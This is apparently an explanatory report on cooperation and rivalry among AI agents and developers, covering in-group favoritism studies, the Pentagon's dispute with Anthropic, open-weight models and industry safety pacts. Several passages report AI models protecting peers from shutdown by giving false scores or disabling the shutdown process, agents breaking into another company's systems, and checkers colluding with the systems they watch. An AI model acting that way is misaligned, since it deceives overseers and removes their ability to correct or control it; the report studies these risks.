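Favoritism may depend on labels more than on any real similarity. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked groups of 9 to 25 agents to agree on a leader or on which members to remove. When the agents could see each member's model family, they split into factions by family, and the groups' success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. The agents also formed factions when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colors, but not when the researchers removed them.

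Agents that divide by developer may be slow to unite against people, but a shared label such as "AI" might unite them. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models were more inclined to discount an outside group's majority view than to favor their own group's. They didn't discount the views of human majorities, but they favored their own group most strongly when the majority was made up of AIs.

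Other evidence suggests that favoritism can be negligible. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google graded about 450 records of AI behavior on a five-point scale. The judges favored their own developer's models by only 0.01 points after the researchers adjusted for how each judge used the scale. A model may have less reason to take sides when it grades a finished transcript than when it works with another agent.

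The most worrying results come from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which tested eight models on tasks that could lead to another model's shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the other model without being asked and against their instructions, for example by giving it a false score or disabling the shutdown process. They did this more often for a model that had cooperated with them before, and in some conditions the rate reached 99 percent.

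The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the cause might be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or something like AI solidarity. A later replication replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they protected the AI, which favors the first explanation. Either explanation is a problem for an overseer who needs an honest report.

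### From selling goods to bargaining over humans

The market experiments come closest to the case of banks lending to a debtor state. In both, collusion profits the colluding parties' owners at the expense of a weaker customer. In the *AI 2027* deal, by contrast, the AIs betray their owners for goals of their own. No pricing experiment tested that, because the models had to earn money for a firm and collusion helped them do it. In the shutdown tests, models protected another model against their instructions, but they didn't bargain for anything in return.

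Pricing games also make it unusually easy to sustain a cartel. The sellers met hundreds of times, usually saw every price and could punish cheating in the next round. A deal over who controls the world's computers or weapons might happen only once, so the threat of later punishment would not enforce it. The AIs would then need some other way to trust each other, such as the easy coordination that Dai expects.

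In most of these markets, a formula simulated the customers. They could buy less when prices rose, but they couldn't invite another seller or make a private deal with an existing one. Human officials can do both, as Zhang Zhidong did when he got a better railway loan from a German group. A new competitor succeeded in Garra's experiment, which suggests that this approach might work against AI sellers too, at least while humans can still tell which offer is better.

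Separate owners, different developers and a lack of communication were often not enough to make AIs compete, and this finding does carry over to the argument for a multipolar world. In Lee's results, Claude firms colluded strongly with Gemini firms but much less with DeepSeek firms, so an AI that humans rely on as a counterweight needs testing against the particular rivals it will face.

Outside the laboratory, AI agents have cooperated without being asked to. In a 2026 incident, agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Del Giudice and colleagues report that about 700 of some 1,200 independently launched agents had organized themselves on a shared message board. Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR, which attributed the agents' participation to a general willingness to help one another. Some gave up their own task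 scores to test techniques for the others. These agents all belonged to one company and may have seen themselves as parts of a single whole, so the incident is weak evidence of whether rivals would do the same.

It matters more for companies that use one AI to check another's work. A checker that helps the system it is supposed to watch falsely reassures people, which may be worse than having no checker. Cassel and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown that models' regard for one another leads to this kind of collusion in current systems.

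## Playing AI developers and AI powers against each other

People already choose between rival AI suppliers, though for now these are companies and governments run by other people. In November 2026 the best models were close to equal. The research group Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's model roughly tied Anthropic's on an index that combines many benchmarks. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's model third overall but about level with Anthropic's as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. A customer with three good suppliers seems better placed than Cavid Bey was in 1910, but that depends on how hard it is to switch.

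### Who can switch, and at what cost

Suppose a company pays supplier A $1 million a year, and supplier B offers an equally good model for the same price. Switching to B would cost the company $300,000, because its staff would have to rewrite instructions, reconnect software and repeat tests. If the company plans two years ahead, A can charge almost $150,000 a year more than B before it loses the customer. If keeping B's model connected as a backup costs $50,000 a year and lets the company switch at almost no cost, the backup is worth paying for even if the company never uses it.

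The US government's break with Anthropic in 2026 provides unusually direct evidence about these costs. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's personnel office blocked access immediately and the Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the next week. The Pentagon, which used Claude in classified systems, allowed itself six months to stop. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations warned that some of their members would have to reengineer their products. These cases show how fast customers could stop using Claude, but not how well the replacements worked.

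Official approval can take longer than the technical work. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects, and a rival without such approval can't replace it for that work, however good the rival's model is.

Competition has not always lowered the advertised price either. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* includes comments from Artificial Analysis that GPT-6 Astra equaled Anthropic's Fable 5 at coding for less money. But OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, up from $4 and $20 for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would have to use 60 percent fewer tokens than Sol to do a job for the same money. On a more general set of tests, it used fewer tokens for similar performance, but not few enough to offset the higher price.

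### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. An open-weight model limits what other suppliers can demand, because a customer can reject all their offers and still have AI. The model's developer also can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. Epoch AI put the average gap in early 2026 at four months on its overall index, and its *Open-weight models* lists larger gaps on particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by a British government institute. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks, some of which have private questions.

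| What the estimate measures | How far open-weight models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability, from January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
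| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. An eight-month delay matters little to a company that wants its invoices sorted, but a lot to a bank whose attackers use the newest models.

Open weights also create a danger for people other than the customer. Semafor points out that users can remove an open model's guardrails, including those against misuse of its cyber and biological capabilities. Nobody can take the model back, which protects customers from their supplier but also lets criminals keep using it.

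### The Pentagon replaces Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block its requests.

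In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but wanted to keep those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. The Pentagon held that it should be able to use the model for anything the law permits.

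The Pentagon had plausible replacements for Claude, but no immediate ones. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), Claude was then the only model available on classified systems. OpenAI, Google and xAI supplied models for unclassified systems and had lifted their ordinary safeguards there.

At a meeting on February 24, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" and that none of them would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. A buyer with an equally good alternative doesn't need to force anyone to sell, so the second threat suggests that Hegseth's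 alternatives were not as good as he claimed.

Anthropic refused, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on projects unrelated to defense. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of the pressure therefore came from the threat to its other business. A creditor power could similarly put pressure on a debtor that borrowed elsewhere by closing its ports to it.

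OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that permits "all lawful purposes", but lists three uses that OpenAI rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI would run the model on cloud servers with its own safety filters, and its staff would stay involved. On March 2 the two sides added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans. A new supplier could apparently still win concessions from the Pentagon while the Pentagon was losing its only classified model.

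Observers dispute how much OpenAI got. The weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says later changes would not weaken the contract because it refers to the rules in force when the company signed. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance misleading at best. OpenAI's control of the servers may protect its limits better than the wording does, and Anthropic had no comparable way to enforce its own.

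DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that by May 1 the Pentagon had agreements for classified work with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight accepted "lawful operational use". Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, said the Pentagon had learned that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He had also added open-weight models, which no supplier can withdraw.

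Anthropic kept some leverage where no other developer matched it. In April it announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and the White House discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA were already using the model. Meanwhile, the government was still defending its order to stop using Anthropic's products.

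### Choosing a supplier and punishing one

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Pentagon could choose any supplier but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She noted that on March 4, a day after the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a risk, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

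On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

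Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it, while Judge Katsas was concerned with what Anthropic might build into a model beforehand. That concern is reasonable, but it applies to every developer whose models the buyer can't fully inspect, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Changing suppliers therefore only gives another company the same power.

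Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in the appeals court that a government that disliked Claude could simply not buy it. On October 13, the company asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in the government's favor since 2018.

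The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* concludes that the military will replace any company that sets limits with one that doesn't. This is slightly overstated, since OpenAI kept some limits. But with eight suppliers, no company can prevent a military use by refusing it.

The case for this outcome is that voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. The case against is that Anthropic's limits protected people who weren't party to the sale, such as an American whose movements the military tracks, and who can't take the military's business to another developer. Competition among suppliers reduced protection for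 these people while giving the Pentagon more room for maneuver.

If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, do without the best models or force a developer to supply it. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer all developers the same terms as OpenAI. That would have stopped companies from competing to drop safeguards only if the Pentagon had treated those terms as a minimum.

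### Countries between American and Chinese AI

A country without a leading developer of its own can buy American AI, run Chinese open-weight models, or do both. The Chinese models are good enough to make this a real choice. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Companies choose which benchmarks to publish, so these results probably make the model look better than it is.

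But a country also needs chips. At one byte per parameter, Kimi-K3's weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, about the combined memory of twenty Nvidia H200 chips. Running it for a whole civil service would take many more. Nvidia dominates the market for such chips, and the US government controls their export, so a country that chooses a Chinese model may still need American permission to run it at scale.

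The United Arab Emirates has bargained with some success. Its main AI company, G42, said in late 2023 that it would phase out its Chinese equipment because it could not work with both Chinese and American partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, and that November the US Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips or their equivalent. In return, the Emirates accepted American security conditions and promised to finance data centers in the United States.

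American officials defended such sales partly by arguing that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would otherwise win the customers. The Emirates therefore seem to have gained from the rivalry, though they also had money and cheap energy to offer. They could sell their promise to give up Chinese equipment only once, like a railway concession. If the United States later tightens its conditions, G42 will have to rebuild its ties to Chinese suppliers before it can threaten to turn to them.

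Malaysia had less success. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei chips with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The ministry withdrew the statement a day later. The US Commerce Department had just warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, even outside the United States. Malaysia also hosted many data centers that depended on American chips, and choosing Huawei could have put its access to those chips at risk.

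In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, while exempting 18 close allies. Nvidia and Microsoft objected that the limits would push customers toward China, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May. Countries that had never negotiated with Beijing benefited, as a borrower can benefit from a competing offer it did not seek.

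China may also narrow the choice. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites or technology already public. Countries could keep the models they have downloaded but would be less sure of getting the next ones. A model six months behind today will be much further behind in two years if no newer one replaces it.

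### Why racing can weaken safety

Customers benefit when developers race to offer them better models, but the race also makes careful testing expensive. Suppose two developers each have a new model ready, and each would give up $50 million for the added safety of three more months of testing. The delay would cost a developer $200 million in lost sales if it waited alone, but only $20 million if its rival waited too. So each will delay if its rival does, but not otherwise.

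Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined a more general version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team chooses how much care to take, and care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the less care it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The danger can grow when there are more teams and when the teams dislike a rival winning. It also grows when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind may take less care in order to catch up.

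The model leaves out the ways competition can improve safety. A developer whose AI deletes a customer's files may lose that customer, and rivals have good reason to publicize one another's failures. This pressure works best when the customer suffers the harm. If an AI helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may not be a customer of the developer, and the developer's customers may notice no difference in the product.

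*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

### Is an agreement to slow down a cartel?

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies on behalf of subscribers across the United States.

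The subscribers argue that they are paying for products that rivals have agreed to improve more slowly. They accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for rules or for an exemption from antitrust law. They object to a private agreement that would, in the words of their complaint, "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lawyer also said that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies set the safety rules among themselves.

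The companies might answer that four public statements of support are not a contract. If they did agree, they would have little protection under American law. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price because, it said, low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. But the engineers' rule concerned fees, and a delay for testing is more closely connected to the danger it is supposed to reduce.

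Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said the work did not need to wait for an exemption. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy.

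Rivals who say they must cooperate for the public's safety deserve suspicion. In 1912 the British Foreign Office defended the China Consortium partly as a safeguard against reckless lending, but its terms also suited the banks. AI companies that slow down together could spend less on chips and sell each model for longer, and they would benefit even if the danger were imaginary. But the same agreement might prevent a disaster that no subscriber could avoid by switching to another chatbot. Such agreements differ in how much they take from users and in whom they protect.

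| What rivals agree on | What users may lose | Whom it may protect | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, or which customers each will serve | Lower prices and any better offer | Nobody but the companies | It is an ordinary cartel |
| The pace of development | Earlier access to better models | People a dangerous model could harm | It saves the companies money even if there is no danger |
| Uses they will refuse | Some lawful services | People under surveillance or attack | Companies overrule elected governments |
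| Tests and outside audits | A little time and money | Users and outsiders | New companies may not be able to afford them |
| Reports of accidents and security flaws | Very little | Anyone exposed to the same flaw | Regular meetings make other deals easier |

An exemption is easiest to justify for audits and accident reports, which can reduce danger without setting the quality or price of products. An agreement on pace is harder to judge, because users are certain to lose something, while experts dispute the size of the harm it is meant to prevent. It would be easier to defend if someone other than the companies set the pace and could end the agreement once the danger had passed. It would also need exceptions for releases that make people safer, such as a model that repairs flaws an earlier one can exploit.

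### Limits that rivals can check

OpenAI soon proposed something more specific than a general slowdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually come next, then

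perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. A better model has a lower one.

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They praised competition because it gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power", but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their plan, developers would have to add safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies could still compete on price and service below the limit.

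Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but thought perplexity missed much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. A company could stop improving its model's predictions and still make the model more capable through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. A limit on perplexity would push companies toward that kind of training.

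Members of a safety agreement face the same temptations to cheat as members of a lenders' cartel. With two equal members and a 20 percent chance of detecting each violation, the agreement holds only if each member values next year's benefit at least 0.83 times as much as this year's, compared with 0.5 when every violation is visible. Even 0.83 may be too low for AI, because a developer that cheats might gain a lead that its rivals can never close, and then it would not need to fear retaliation.

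Publishing scores without agreeing on limits could even make the race worse, if Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right about how teams react when they learn they are slightly behind. But developers already compare themselves on public benchmarks, so the added danger may be small.

### When governments join the agreement

A government can require every developer to do the same thing, so that none loses business by being careful. On September 29 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, agreeing to a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

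Users lose little from these commitments, which neither set prices nor limit capability. The commitments also reduce the disadvantage of acting alone, because the main American rivals have accepted the same duties. But a voluntary promise depends on the government's willingness to punish a company that breaks it, and the same government buys AI from most of the signatories. In its dispute with Anthropic, it had just used its buying power to remove a supplier's limits.

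American rules also do nothing to slow Chinese developers, so some American companies and officials argue that restraint at home would give China the lead. This argument is much stronger against a long pause than against measures that delay development by a few weeks, since a leader can stay ahead despite a short delay. Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States, and each side's fear of falling behind then gives the other a reason to hurry.

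The United States and China agreed in September to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A warning that an AI system has escaped control would help people in every country without making anyone's AI more expensive.

Other countries would have more to fear from a deal over customers. If the United States and China promised not to sell chips or models in each other's preferred regions, Malaysia and the Emirates would be in Persia's position after the Anglo-Russian deal of 1907. Limits on open-weight models would be harder for other countries to judge, because they could keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals but would also take away the one kind of AI that no foreign government can switch off.

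After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That promise would protect people who buy nothing from either country. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that neither side had put the promise in a written statement.
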